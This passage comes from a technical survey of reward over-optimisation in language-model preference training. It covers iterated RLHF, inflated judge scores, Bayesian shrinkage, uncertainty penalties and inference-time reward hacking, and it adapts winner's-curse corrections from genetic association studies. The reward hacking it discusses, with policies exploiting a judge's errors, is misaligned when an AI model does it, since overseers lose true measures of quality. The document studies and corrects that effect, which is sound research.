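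Many developers train offline first and then continue online. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that stronger offline penalties led to more over-optimisation online, although a cautious offline stage might be expected to limit it. The evidence is weak. The paper tests only three penalty strengths, and its measure divides each score by its starting value, which makes one curve fall to minus three million. The paper also interprets negative values as a sign that the judge scores too high, although by its own definition they mean that true performance grew faster than the judge's score.

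### Correcting the judge with new labels

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measured how much new labels help over four rounds of training. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold judge labelled the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then fitted a new 70-million-parameter reward model and trained a 410-million-parameter policy against it for 6,000 steps. They recorded both the reward model's scores and the gold scores, so the experiment measures inflation, but only for online training.

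The gap between the two scores narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold score collapsed and turned negative beyond a KL of about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after the fourth under every design.

The best design kept the labels from every round and restarted the policy from the original reference policy each time. Its later reward models had both more labels and more recent ones, so either or both could have helped. Another version, which fit each reward model only to the newest 1,000 instructions, also did much better in the fourth round than in the first, so recent labels help even when their number stays the same. Keeping all the labels improved results further.

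Restarting matters because over-optimisation persists across rounds. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, policies that had over-optimised early did not recover, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. A better reward model could no longer correct them, partly because their responses had become too uniform for further training to have much effect. Averaging the reward models from different rounds worked no better than using the latest one, at least with the smallest reward models.

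The running example illustrates roughly how much new labels could help. Suppose all the judge's persistent error comes from having too few labels, and its variance is inversely proportional to their number. Four times as many labels would reduce that variance from 0.6 to 0.15. For a policy trained with a KL penalty to 1.84 nats, the true gain would rise from 1.51 to 1.79 and the inflation would fall from 0.91 to 0.27. The real share of the measured gain would rise from 62.5% to 87%.

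That is a best case, because the gold judge that supplied the labels also defined true quality, so the experiment could not have revealed systematic errors in the labels. If human labellers consistently overrate confident answers, their new labels will contain the same error, and the refitted judge will learn it again.

### Which regime improves more, and which inflates more

The evidence favours online training on true gain. It did better in the controlled comparison with a gold judge and in mathematics with an answer checker, and outside judges preferred its responses when the prompts were everyday requests. Refreshing the responses periodically gives most of the benefit, so a developer who can't run a fully online loop should still consider generating new pairs from time to time.

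Inflation is harder to compare. A brief search found no study that reports both measured and true gains for offline and online training under one judge. Lanchantin and colleagues come close, using one reward model to label the data for both regimes and separate judges to evaluate the results. Which regime inflates gains more probably depends on where the offline labels came from.

Suppose first that the same judge labels both datasets. In the normal model, inflation is a fixed share of the measured gain, so the run with the larger measured gain also has more inflation. In the running example, if an online run gains 2.42 points on the judge's score, 1.51 of those points are true gain and 0.91 are inflation. If an offline run gains 1.20 points, 0.75 are true gain and 0.45 are inflation. The online run therefore leads by 1.22 points on the judge's score and by 0.76 points in true gain.

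In practice, the real share of the measured gain may differ between online and offline training. Online training moves the policy toward responses that a frozen judge scores less accurately, which should reduce the real share. Offline training can drift toward unlabelled responses that are bad. This also inflates the measured gain if the judge doesn't score those responses as bad; otherwise, the measured and real gains fall together.

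Suppose that people label the offline pairs while the online policy trains against a reward model, as in the usual comparison between DPO and RLHF. If the people's mistakes are unrelated to the reward model's, the offline policy has no tendency to learn the reward model's errors. If both policies had a true gain of 1.51, the reward model would score the offline policy at 1.51 and the online one at 2.42, and the entire difference of 0.91 would be inflation. A reward model used in online training is therefore biased toward the online policy when it is used to compare the two. The bias is smaller if the reward model learned from the same human labels, because the offline policy may have picked up some of the same mistakes.

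Offline policies can also get inflated scores from a judge they never trained against. Nguyen and colleagues trained several offline methods on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences, then compared the models' responses with the dataset's preferred ones. A reward model gave ordinary DPO a win rate of 82%, while GPT-4 gave it 71%. For DPO with a length penalty, the figures were 84% and 58%, which placed it second of five methods under the reward model and last under GPT-4. Without human ratings we can't tell which judge was more accurate, but the choice of judge clearly affects the measured results of offline training too.

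Researchers could run the missing experiment with existing methods. They would use one judge to label both the stored pairs and the online samples, train a series of policies in each regime, and collect human ratings for policies with the same gain in the judge's score. They would match policies on this gain instead of on KL because the two regimes produce different gains at the same KL. If the offline and online policies had equal human ratings, the same correction would work for both, but if the online policies had lower ratings, developers would need to discount online gains more.

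## Shrinking a selected score toward a prior

A developer who knows a judge's reliability can correct a selected score with one multiplication. Smith and Winkler derived this correction from Bayes' rule and called it "disciplined skepticism". The correction lowers the reported gain whenever the judge makes errors. It changes the choice of response or policy only if the scores differ in reliability or the options have different priors.

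### Computing the posterior mean

The decision maker first specifies a prior, which is a probability distribution for the options' true values, and a second distribution for the estimates' errors. Bayes' rule combines these with each option's estimate to give a posterior distribution for that option's true value. The decision maker then ranks the options by their posterior means and uses the winner's posterior mean, not its original estimate, as its expected value.

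If values and errors are normal, the posterior mean is a weighted average:

posterior mean = α · score + (1 − α) · prior mean

α = 1 / (1 + error variance / variance of true values)

The factor α is the reliability. In the running example it is 0.5, and the prior mean is zero because we measure quality relative to the reference policy's average. The best-of-16 winners' average score of 2.50 therefore shrinks to 1.25, which is their true gain.

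The posterior variance is (1 − α) times the variance of true quality, or 0.5 here. A single response that scores 2.50 has a 95% chance of having a true quality between −0.14 and 2.64. Averaging over the winners for 500 prompts reduces the margin to ±0.06 if the reliability is known exactly, but in practice uncertainty about the reliability matters more.

Scoring the winners again doesn't change their average estimate of 1.25. Their second scores average 2.00, so the two scores together average 2.25. The mean of two scores has an error variance of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.556, and 2.25 × 0.556 = 1.25. The second scores make the estimate for each response more precise, but shrinkage had already corrected the average for the luck in the first scores.

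### Why the correction survives selection

An unbiased estimate is right on average over repeated estimates of the same true value. Smith and Winkler, in a passage quoted in the discussion of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, explain that decision makers instead need a figure that is right on average across cases with the same estimates, because they know the estimates but not the true values.

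The posterior mean is that figure by definition, and the proof in *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) follows almost at once. Let V stand for all the scores and k for the option with the highest posterior mean. Once we know V, we know k, so:

average of (true value of k − posterior mean of k), given V = 0

This holds for every possible V, so the expected disappointment is zero overall.

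The argument holds whenever the choice depends only on the scores, so it also covers a developer who keeps the response with the highest raw score, and the acceptance rules that Hu and Tang test in self-improvement loops. A developer can therefore correct the reported score without changing the selection procedure.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* also proves that, for any set of scores, choosing the option with the highest posterior mean gives at least as high an expected value as any other rule. Because this holds for every set of scores, it also holds on average.

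Andrew Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse is in the optimistic estimate, not the decision. In his example, an analyst faces a decision tree with many separate choices, picks the better-looking option at each one, and then averages the estimates. The average is too high because every choice adds an upward bias. A best-of-n evaluation has the same structure, with one choice per prompt, so adding prompts makes the measured gain more precise but no less inflated.

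### When shrinkage changes the choice

Shrinkage can reverse the order of two scores only when their reliabilities differ. Suppose response A scores 2.4 with a reliability of 0.4, and response B scores 2.0 with a reliability of 0.6. Their posterior means are 0.96 and 1.20, so B is the better choice. Reliabilities can differ when the judge has scored one response several times and another only once, or when one response is in a language or format that was rare in the judge's training data.

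Ignoring such differences can lead to much worse choices. *The best cause will disappoint you*, a February 2026 post by the pseudonymous writer titotal, simulates a choice between speculative and well-tested charities. Both kinds have the same distribution of true effects, but the estimates for speculative charities have four times the error spread. Picking the highest estimate selects a speculative charity 93% of the time, and that choice is usually wrong. Excluding speculative charities saves almost twice as many lives on average. If errors for the well-tested charities are half as spread out as the true effects, as in the post's basic model, α is 0.8 for them and 0.2 for the speculative ones. A speculative estimate would then have to be four times as high as a well-tested one to win.

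That calculation requires knowing which estimates are noisy. In the discussion of *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), another post about charities, a commenter cites Denrell and Liu (2012) on what happens when reliability varies a lot between options. An extreme score can then be a sign of unreliability. Suppose true quality has variance 1, and the judge's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for half the responses and 4 for the other half, but the developer can't tell which half a response belongs to. A score of 2 implies an expected quality of 0.79, while a score of 4 implies only 0.26, because almost every score that high comes from the noisy half.

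Some direct evidence suggests that posterior means improve choices between models. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) searches among variants of a language model for one with better benchmark results. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy on the selection set rose from about 80% to 88%, with no improvement on held-out problems. A version that allowed for noise and chose the final model by posterior mean raised the worst of nine runs to 71% without lowering the best. Because this version changed both the search and the final choice, we can't attribute the improvement to the posterior mean alone.

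### Where the prior comes from

In preference training, the natural prior mean for a prompt is the average score of the reference policy's responses to it. Shrinking toward the average over all prompts would make a response look better just because its prompt was easy. The spread of the reference policy's scores gives their total variance, 2 in the running example, but doesn't show how much of it comes from true quality and how much from error.

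A pilot study with human labels makes that division. The α in the formula is the slope of human ratings on judge scores within prompts, which the section on reliability describes.

Past runs can supply a prior for the gain of a whole run or of a single change. *SAGE* (2026), a system that optimises prompts, uses such a prior for its own accepted changes and describes their combined gain of 29.4% as optimistic. It estimates that the changes it tested had an average true effect of 1.02%, with a standard deviation of 1.88%, while the typical standard error of a measurement was 3.05%. These figures make α about 0.28, so a change measured at +5% shrinks to about +2.1%. Estimating a prior from the same effects it corrects is called empirical Bayes, and geneticists have developed it much further.

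Past results from ordinary runs may be a poor guide to an exceptional one. With a normal prior, the formula shrinks a real breakthrough by the same factor as a lucky measurement. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025), a paper on online product experiments, gives each experiment its own scale factor in addition to a common one. This makes the prior heavier-tailed, so very large effects shrink proportionally less.

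### What a wrong prior does

The proof assumes that the prior matches the population the options come from. If a developer overestimates the spread of true quality, α is too high and some of the inflation remains. The easiest way to make this mistake is to use the repeat correlation as α, which in the running example gives a reported gain of 2.00 instead of 1.25.

An error in the prior mean matters less, because it is multiplied by 1 − α in the result. With α = 0.5, a prior mean that is 0.4 too high raises the reported gain by 0.2.

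With a very flat prior, α is close to 1 and the posterior means are almost the same as the raw scores, so it seems paradoxical that they can be unbiased when the raw scores are biased. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* explains that they are unbiased only if the true values are as widely spread as the prior implies, in which case the errors seldom change the winner and there is little inflation to remove. People who are unsure tend to choose priors flatter than the truth, so some of the bias will probably remain in practice, according to the post. It recommends Smith and Winkler's hierarchical prior, which treats the prior mean as uncertain and uses the average of the estimates to inform it.

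### The objection from deep uncertainty

*The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, whose author worked on cost-effectiveness models at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic. When nobody understands the sources of error, any prior is a guess, and the correction makes that guess look more precise than it is. Ben-Haim raises the same problem, asking where the probability distributions are supposed to come from.

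Ben-Haim's alternative needs no prior. It sets a minimum acceptable value and ranks options by how large an error they could tolerate before falling below it:

robustness = (estimate − minimum) / typical error

If responses A and B both have a true-quality variance of 1, their errors have standard deviations of 1.22 and 0.82. B is more robust for a minimum of 1.0 (1.22 against 1.14), but A is more robust for a minimum of 1.5 (0.73 against 0.61). This method can be used to choose between responses, but it still requires an error size for each one, and it doesn't estimate the gain.

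In the discussion of the 2019 post, one commenter asks how anyone could adjust for the curse without using probabilities, at least implicitly. Reporting the raw score amounts to setting α to 1, which is right only if the judge makes no errors. The commenter adds that other selection rules create similar curses. If we favour options that look good under many models, we will tend to pick options that did well under so many partly by luck. Rough corrections are also possible. According to *The best cause will disappoint you*, GiveWell makes no explicit adjustment for the optimizer's curse but multiplies its deworming estimates by 0.13 to allow for doubts about replication.

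The reply is stronger for preference training than for charity. A developer can measure the prior by drawing thousands of responses from one policy and paying people to rate some of them. Even without human ratings, repeated scoring gives an upper limit on α if the normal model holds and the scores are on the scale of true quality. The objection still applies after training, when the policy may write responses unlike any in the pilot. A developer who can't collect new ratings should then report the gain for a range of plausible reliabilities.

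### Penalising uncertainty

Two common alternatives to the posterior mean for choosing with an uncertain reward are penalising uncertain scores and selecting less strongly. The table applies each approach to responses A and B.

| Rule | A | B | Expected quality of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest raw score | 2.40 | 2.00 | 0.96 |
| Highest posterior mean | 0.96 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Highest raw score minus half the error variance | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.20 |
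| Random choice, with probability proportional to exp(raw score) | 60% | 40% | 1.06 |

The penalty correctly picks B, but a slightly smaller penalty would have picked A. The value of 1.67 it gives B is also not a useful estimate of quality. The random choice does better than always picking A but slightly worse than a coin toss, because the raw scores rank the two responses in the wrong order.

A penalty on uncertainty matters only if uncertainty varies between responses. In the running example, every score has the same error variance, so the penalty subtracts the same amount from each. Neither best-of-n nor a policy trained with a KL penalty would change, so the inflation would stay the same.

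Early work got the uncertainty from the reward model itself. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) trained a 70-million-parameter reward model by adjusting a small set of added weights. They then used a normal distribution to approximate the range of weights compatible with the training labels. This gives every response a variance as well as a score, and the variance should be larger for responses unlike the training data. Each response's mean score is the ordinary reward model's score, so the correction comes entirely from subtracting a multiple of the variance or standard deviation.

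They tested the penalties with 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and a 7-billion-parameter gold judge. Under the ordinary reward model, the gold score eventually fell as n grew, and both penalties reduced this decline. The variance penalty was perhaps slightly better at low KL. Averaging several reward models also did much better than using one. However, this kind of variance reflects a shortage of labels. If the labels consistently favour long answers, the variance can be low even when the model's scores are wrong.

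Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the size of the penalty instead of leaving it to trial and error. They imagine an adversary who can make the reward for each response worse than the developer believes, but who pays β for every nat of KL divergence from the developer's beliefs. The worst case is an effective reward of

−β · log( average of exp(−r/β) )

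where the average runs over the possible rewards for that response. If those rewards are normal with mean μ and variance σ², the expression becomes μ − σ²/(2β). With the β of 0.66 from the running example, the penalty is 0.76 times the variance.

The formula connects several rules that developers already used for groups of reward models. A very large β gives the group's average score, and a β near zero gives its lowest score. Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response at 3 and two score it at −1, for an average of 2.2. At β = 1, the effective reward is 0.54 and the normal approximation gives 0.78, a tolerable error. At β = 0.25, the effective reward is −0.60, but the approximation gives −3.49, far below the lowest score in the group. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation for small groups, because a handful of scores is too few to estimate the finer shape of the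 distribution. With five models, even the estimate of the variance has a relative error of about 71%.

Bayes' rule alone doesn't justify the variance penalty. In the same paper, a Bayesian derivation without the adversary gives μ + σ²/(2β), so uncertainty raises the effective reward. If the developer wants to maximize expected quality minus the usual KL penalty, the right reward is μ, with no variance term. Penalizing variance therefore makes sense for a developer who is averse to risk or suspects that μ is too high where σ² is large. According to the paper, which is purely theoretical, the penalty helps only if the variance is well calibrated.

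Yu and colleagues penalise unfamiliar responses directly, using a method they call caution. They train a small network on the policy's typical responses to predict the reward model's internal features. The network predicts poorly on unusual responses, so they use its squared error as the penalty. They trained it only on responses to grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K), then tested best-of-512 on GSM8K and two other benchmarks. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model generated the responses.

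| Benchmark | Best accuracy at any n, reward model | Best-of-512, reward model | Best-of-512, reward model and penalty | Best-of-512, penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three benchmarks, but on two of them, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical response would have worked better. The results are therefore good evidence for using a penalty when the reward model is poor, but weaker evidence about what happens when it is good. The penalty's weight also matters. On GSM8K, accuracy at n = 512 rose from 71.2% with no penalty to 76.0% at a weight of 0.4 and 81.0% at 0.8, and finding the best weight requires an answer key. In open-ended writing, penalizing unusual responses could also reject the most original good ones.

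### Selecting less hard

Under the normal model, reducing n lowers the true gain and the inflation by the same proportion, so a developer who only wants an accurate estimate should keep n fixed and shrink the score. Reducing n improves the choice when true quality falls at high scores, as in the earlier heavy-tailed example.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, treat this decline as a winner's curse and look for the selection strength at which true quality peaks. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, needs a sample of responses with both judge scores and true scores. It converts each judge score to a percentile u between 0 and 1, then finds the n at which

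average of [ true score × (1 + n · ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ ] = 0

with the average taken over all percentiles. The expression is the rate at which true quality changes with n. Its weights are positive above the percentile e^(−1/n) and negative below it. At n = 16 the dividing point is the 94th percentile, so a larger n helps as long as responses above that point are better, on a weighted average, than those below it.

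The same method tunes two variants of best-of-n. Soft best-of-n draws n responses and picks one at random, favouring high scores to a degree set by a parameter λ. At λ = 0 every response is equally likely to be picked, and at very large λ the procedure becomes ordinary best-of-n. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of responses and keeps the one with the highest score. When rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it comes within 0.007 nats of the optimal KL-penalised policy with the same average reward. A developer could therefore use it to preview how true quality might change with the strength of a KL penalty, without training a policy for each strength.

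In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues used a judge that was perfect except in the top 5% of scores, where higher scores meant lower quality. From roughly n = 50, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. They also trained 44-million-parameter judges on labels from a gold judge and applied them to 12,600 responses for each of 800 prompts. Tuning λ found the peak in cases where the true reward rose and then fell. When a judge's scores were inversely related to true quality throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which leaves the reference policy unchanged.

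True quality can have more than one turning point as n grows, so their theorem, which allows at most one for any bounded measure of quality, is too broad. Suppose that responses a judge scores between the 50th and 90th percentiles are correct, as are those above the 99th, and all others are wrong. Best-of-n then picks a correct response 63% of the time at n = 3, 29% at n = 25 and 63% again at n = 100, and it keeps improving after that. A developer should plot the whole curve before accepting the first peak.

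Tuning also requires many true scores in the range that determines the best n. For n = 64, the dividing point is above the 98th percentile, so the developer would need to rate extra top scorers and weight them to account for the oversampling. The tuned n is chosen because it scored best among the settings compared, so its true score on the tuning prompts will be slightly too high.

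## Applying corrections from genetic association studies

Geneticists face the same selection problem on a much larger scale. A genome-wide association study tests up to several million variants (places where people's DNA differs) for links with a trait, such as height or a disease, in many thousands of people. Researchers divide each variant's estimated effect by its standard error to get a z-score. Chance alone produces some large z-scores among so many tests, so they usually report only variants with a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸, which takes a z-score of about 5.45 in either direction. Many true effects are too small to pass this threshold reliably, and they pass mainly in studies that happen to overestimate them. *The projack* describes a psoriasis scan of 480,000 variants in which all ten reported effects shrank when researchers measured them again in a larger group of people.

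The overestimate depends on power, which is the chance that an effect passes the threshold. An effect with 10% power is overestimated by 1.76 standard errors, on average, in the studies where it passes. The overestimate is 0.80 standard errors with 50% power and 0.20 with 90% power. A developer who keeps only the changes that look clearly better overestimates their gains in the same way. The developer also has an estimate and a standard error for each candidate, which are the only inputs most of the genetic corrections require.

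### Conditional likelihood

Ghosh, Zou and Wright, in *Estimating odds ratios in genome scans* (2008), correct each reported effect for having passed the threshold. Write z for the observed z-score, μ for the true effect in standard errors, and c for the threshold. Without selection, the likelihood of μ is φ(z − μ), where φ is the standard normal density. If only results above c get reported, we divide by the probability of passing:

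L(μ) = φ(z − μ) / (1 − Φ(c − μ))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The corrected estimate is the μ that makes L largest. It is also the true effect at which passing results would average exactly the z that we observed:

z = μ + φ(c − μ) / (1 − Φ(c − μ))

Suppose a developer keeps a new data mixture only if its z-score against the current one exceeds 1.96, and the standard error is one percentage point. For a measured gain of 3.0 points, the equation gives a corrected gain of μ = 2.52 points. A confirmation run sized for the corrected gain needs about 40% more prompts than one sized for the measured gain.

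For a measured gain of 2.2 points, the corrected estimate is −1.75 points. It is negative because even a mixture with no true effect would average 2.34 points when it passed. This is not strong evidence of harm, because the likelihood is so flat here that its value at a true gain of 1 point is 73% of its value at −1.75. We can therefore infer very little about the size of the gain from a narrow pass. Geneticists usually set such negative estimates to zero.

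The formula has to match the rule the developer used. Geneticists normally report effects in both directions, so their denominator also includes the chance of a z-score below −c, as in *Genetic architecture and biology of youth-onset type 2 diabetes*. With this two-sided version, 3.0 still shrinks to 2.5, but 2.2 shrinks to 0.64, and the corrected value can't change sign. A developer who would have reported a significant loss as readily as a significant gain should use the two-sided version.

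Because the corrected estimate varies so much near the threshold, Ghosh and colleagues also proposed two steadier ones. The first treats L as a probability distribution for μ and takes its mean, and the second averages this mean with the original correction. *Bias-reduced estimators and confidence intervals for odds ratios in genome-wide association studies* (Prentice and Zhong, 2008) also combines estimates, but mixes corrected with uncorrected ones. All of these estimators are biased, and *Bayesian Methods to Overcome the Winner's Curse in Genetic Studies* (Xu, Craiu and Sun, 2011) proves that no unbiased estimator exists when the only data are results that passed the threshold.

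Conditional likelihood also ignores ranking. In a diabetes scan, the top variant had an odds ratio of 1.37 (1 means no effect). The variant was so far past the threshold that the correction left its odds ratio at 1.37, yet a replication study found 1.16. The formula couldn't account for the variant's high rank among several hundred thousand, which was a reason to doubt the estimate. A developer who picks the best of 100 checkpoints needs a method that uses all 100 scores.

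### Tweedie's formula and empirical Bayes

Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) investigates a formula that estimates the true effect from the distribution of all the z-scores:

expected μ given z = z + (slope of log p at z)

where p(z) is the density of z-scores across all candidates. If the density falls steeply at z, there are many more candidates just below z than just above it. A candidate observed at z is then more likely to be a lucky one from below than an unlucky one from above, and the negative slope lowers its estimate.

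If the true effects are normal around zero with variance A, the z-scores have variance 1 + A and the formula reduces to z · A/(1 + A), the reliability correction from the previous section. The formula becomes more useful when effects are not normal. Suppose 90% of candidate changes have no effect and the other 10% have normal effects with a standard deviation of 3.

| Observed z | Corrected by Tweedie's formula | Corrected by one fixed factor (0.47) |
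|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 3.53 | 1.89 |

A z-score of 2 probably belongs to a useless change and shrinks by 84%, while a z-score of 4 almost certainly belongs to a change with a real effect and shrinks by only 12%. The fixed factor is right for the average squared error over all candidates, but it shrinks small z-scores too little and large ones too much. The developer doesn't need to know the share of useless changes (90%) or the standard deviation of the real effects (3), because the correction can be estimated from the histogram of z-scores.

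In *Empirical Bayes Correction for the Winner's Curse in Genetic Association Studies* (2013), Ferguson and colleagues turned this into a procedure for genome scans:

1. Sort all the z-scores into narrow bins of equal width and count them.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the counts.
3. Find the slope of the curve's logarithm at each candidate's z-score and add it to that z-score.

The second step is least reliable at the extremes, where the candidates people care about are but there are few to count. Ferguson and colleagues therefore developed a second estimator that combines this one with conditional likelihood for the top variants. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* (Forde, Hemani and Ferguson, 2023) instead makes the logarithm of the fitted curve a straight line beyond the tenth-highest and tenth-lowest z-scores.

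### Adjusting p-values and converting them back

Bigdeli, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *A simple yet accurate correction for winner's curse*, noticed that corrections for multiple testing move p-values toward 1, while corrections for the winner's curse move z-scores toward 0. Their method, false discovery rate (FDR) inverse quantile transformation, uses a multiple-testing correction to shrink the z-scores. The FDR is the expected share of reported findings that are false.

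This method ranks the candidates from smallest to largest p-value and multiplies each p-value by the number of candidates divided by its rank. If a candidate further down the list has a smaller adjusted p-value, the candidates above it take that value too. Each adjusted p-value is then converted back to a z-score with the original sign. If the best of 100 data mixtures has a z-score of 4.0 and the others are far behind, its two-sided p-value of 0.000063 becomes 0.0063, and the corrected z-score is 2.73. With 10 mixtures, it would be 3.42. The method is the easiest of these corrections to program because it needs no fitted curve, but it has no direct derivation as an estimate of the true effect.

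### The bootstrap

A bootstrap repeats the selection on simulated data and measures how much the simulated winners exceed the values used to generate them. Forde and colleagues' version needs only the estimates and standard errors:

1. Draw a new estimate for each variant from a normal distribution centred on its observed estimate, with its standard error as the standard deviation.
2. Rank the variants by their new z-scores.
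3. For each rank, subtract the observed estimate of the variant now in that place from its new estimate, and divide by its standard error.
4. Smooth these differences across the ranks and subtract the smoothed value from the observed z-score at the same rank.

A genome scan needs only one simulated draw per variant because the smoothing pools information from neighbouring ranks. A developer with a few dozen checkpoints should average over many draws.

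This bootstrap tends to correct too little when the top candidates are close. The observed estimates are more spread out than the true effects, so the simulated rankings are more stable than the real one was. For two equally good candidates with independent errors, the winner's estimate is on average 0.56 standard errors too high, and the bootstrap subtracts only 0.40.

### Bayesian model averaging

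Xu, Craiu and Sun were concerned that corrected estimates vary too much from one study to the next. Their prior gives a reported effect probability ξ of being exactly zero and otherwise spreads it evenly over positive values up to a limit. They run the analysis twice, with a prior mean for ξ of about 94% in the sceptical version and about 6% in the confident one. Both versions use the conditional likelihood to allow for the threshold. The final estimate is a weighted average of the two posterior means. The sceptical version starts with a weight of exp(−c/2), which is 0.38 at a threshold of c = 1.96 and 0.08 at c = 5. The weights then shift toward whichever version fits the data better.

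In simulations with 10% power, a threshold of p < 0.05 and a true effect of 0.095, the average estimate was 0.187 with model averaging and 0.291 with the compromise version of conditional likelihood. Model averaging's typical error was also about half as large (0.148 against 0.273). With more power, the two methods performed similarly. Both methods corrected too much when applied to two variants from a lymphoma study. The original estimates were 0.43 and 0.34, and a larger study later found 0.26 and 0.15. Model averaging reduced the original estimates to 0.15 and 0.12, and the compromise estimator reduced them to 0.18 and 0.10.

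This method's prior rules out harmful changes, so a developer would have to change the prior before using the method. That assumption is reasonable for a variant whose risk-raising version geneticists have already identified, but a new prompt or data mixture can easily make a policy worse.

### Combining the first sample with a replication

A replication study measures the selected variants again in new people. Because their data were not used to select the variants, the new estimates are free of the winner's curse. Researchers often average these with the original estimates to gain precision, which brings some of the bias back.

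Bowden and Dudbridge (2009), in *Unbiased estimation of odds ratios*, showed how to use both samples without this bias. For a single candidate that had to exceed c in the first sample, their estimator reduces to

M − [σ₂² / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)] · φ(w)/Φ(w), with w = (M − c) · √(σ₁² + σ₂²) / σ₁²

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard errors in the two samples, c is in the same units as the estimates, and M is the usual precision-weighted average. Suppose the data mixture that gained 3.0 points gains 2.0 on an equal number of new prompts. The average is 2.5 and the unbiased combination is 2.23. When several candidates go forward, the full formula also uses the first-sample results ranked just above and just below each one, which corrects for rank as well as for the threshold.

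For the diabetes variant that fell from 1.37 to 1.16, the plain combination was 1.23 and the unbiased one was 1.19. In Bowden and Dudbridge's simulations, the unbiased combination was always more accurate than the replication alone, especially when the replication was much smaller than the first sample. But it sometimes had a larger mean squared error than the biased average, and Prentice and Zhong's estimator usually had the smallest error of the four methods compared. A developer who has plenty of new prompts can report the score on them. The combined formula is worth using when new prompts are scarce, for example because people have to rate the responses.

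### How the methods ranked

Forde and colleagues compared their own bootstrap with conditional likelihood, empirical Bayes and FDR inverse quantile transformation. In simulated scans with a million variants and the usual strict significance threshold, the bootstrap reduced the root mean squared error of the reported effects by an average of 15% across eight settings. Conditional likelihood often increased the error, particularly in large samples, because it overcorrected effects near the threshold.

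For a test on real data, they split participants in UK Biobank, a large British health database, into two halves of about 166,000 people each. They found significant variants in one half, corrected their estimated effects, and compared the results with the estimates from the other half. They then repeated this with the halves swapped. The table gives the estimated mean squared error in units of 0.00001.

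| Method | BMI, first half | BMI, second half | Height, first half | Height, second half | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 65 | 148 | 142 | 206 | |
| Conditional likelihood (compromise) | 108 | 103 | 355 | 303 | +58% |
| Empirical Bayes | 36 | 58 | 109 | 146 | −39% |
| FDR inverse quantile transformation | 39 | 56 | 115 | 149 | −37% |
| Bootstrap | 33 | 57 | 111 | 148 | −40% |

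The last three methods are too close to rank with confidence, and Forde and colleagues leave the choice to the user. With a looser threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁴, every method improved on the raw estimates, and these three reduced the error by 65–70% on average across all data sets.

For the third trait, type 2 diabetes, every correction made the estimates worse. One half of the data had 31 significant variants, and all but two had larger effects in the other half. Nearby variants tend to be inherited together, so the 31 variants represented only one or two independent findings, and these happened to be underestimates. Forde and colleagues concluded that their bootstrap, empirical Bayes and FDR inverse quantile transformation need at least 30 independent significant findings to be dependable. The accompanying R package has looser requirements. Its bootstrap runs with as few as five variants and empirical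 Bayes with 50, significant or not, according to *Methods for use with discovery GWAS*, a guide to the package from MRC IEU, a research unit in Bristol.

### What stands for a variant

| Genetic study | Model development | Where the match can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Variant | A checkpoint, prompt or data mixture compared with a baseline | There may be only a few, or each may build on the last |
| People in the sample | Evaluation prompts | Prompts may come in groups of near-duplicates |
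| Estimated effect | Average difference in score from the baseline | It includes the judge's persistent error |
| Standard error | Standard error of that difference across prompts | It covers only luck in the prompts, the sampled responses and the fresh noise |
| Significance threshold | The rule for keeping or reporting a candidate | Developers may not have written the rule down |
| Variants inherited together | Checkpoints from the same run | Thirty checkpoints may amount to two or three independent candidates |
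| Replication cohort | New prompts, scored after the choice | The same judge repeats its persistent errors |

When a candidate and the baseline are scored on the same prompts, the standard error of the candidate's mean gain is the standard deviation of the per-prompt score differences divided by the square root of the number of prompts. Dividing the mean gain by this standard error gives the candidate's z-score, and the procedures above then apply unchanged to a large set of separate candidates.

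Forde and colleagues' bootstrap draws each new estimate independently, but two checkpoints from one run tend to do well or badly on the same prompts, so their errors are correlated. If two equally good checkpoints have errors with a correlation of 0.8, the winner's score is on average 0.25 standard errors too high, compared with 0.56 if the errors were independent. Resampling whole prompts, along with every checkpoint's score on them, preserves this correlation. For two-stage estimates, *Accounting for selection and correlation* extends Bowden and Dudbridge's approach to correlated effects.

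### Transfers that researchers have tested

The best evidence is for the bootstrap. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) applied one to 14 language-model benchmarks in *SOTA or Luck?*. They resample whole tasks, rank the models on each resample, and measure how far the resampled score of the model at each rank exceeds its original score. Each resample contains fewer tasks than the benchmark, which adds noise and makes models with close scores change rank more often. They then scale the result back to the full number of tasks. This reduces the undercorrection described earlier. For two equally good models with independent errors and 500 tasks, their settings would subtract about 0.46 of the expected 0.56 standard errors of inflation, compared with 0.40 for an ordinary bootstrap.

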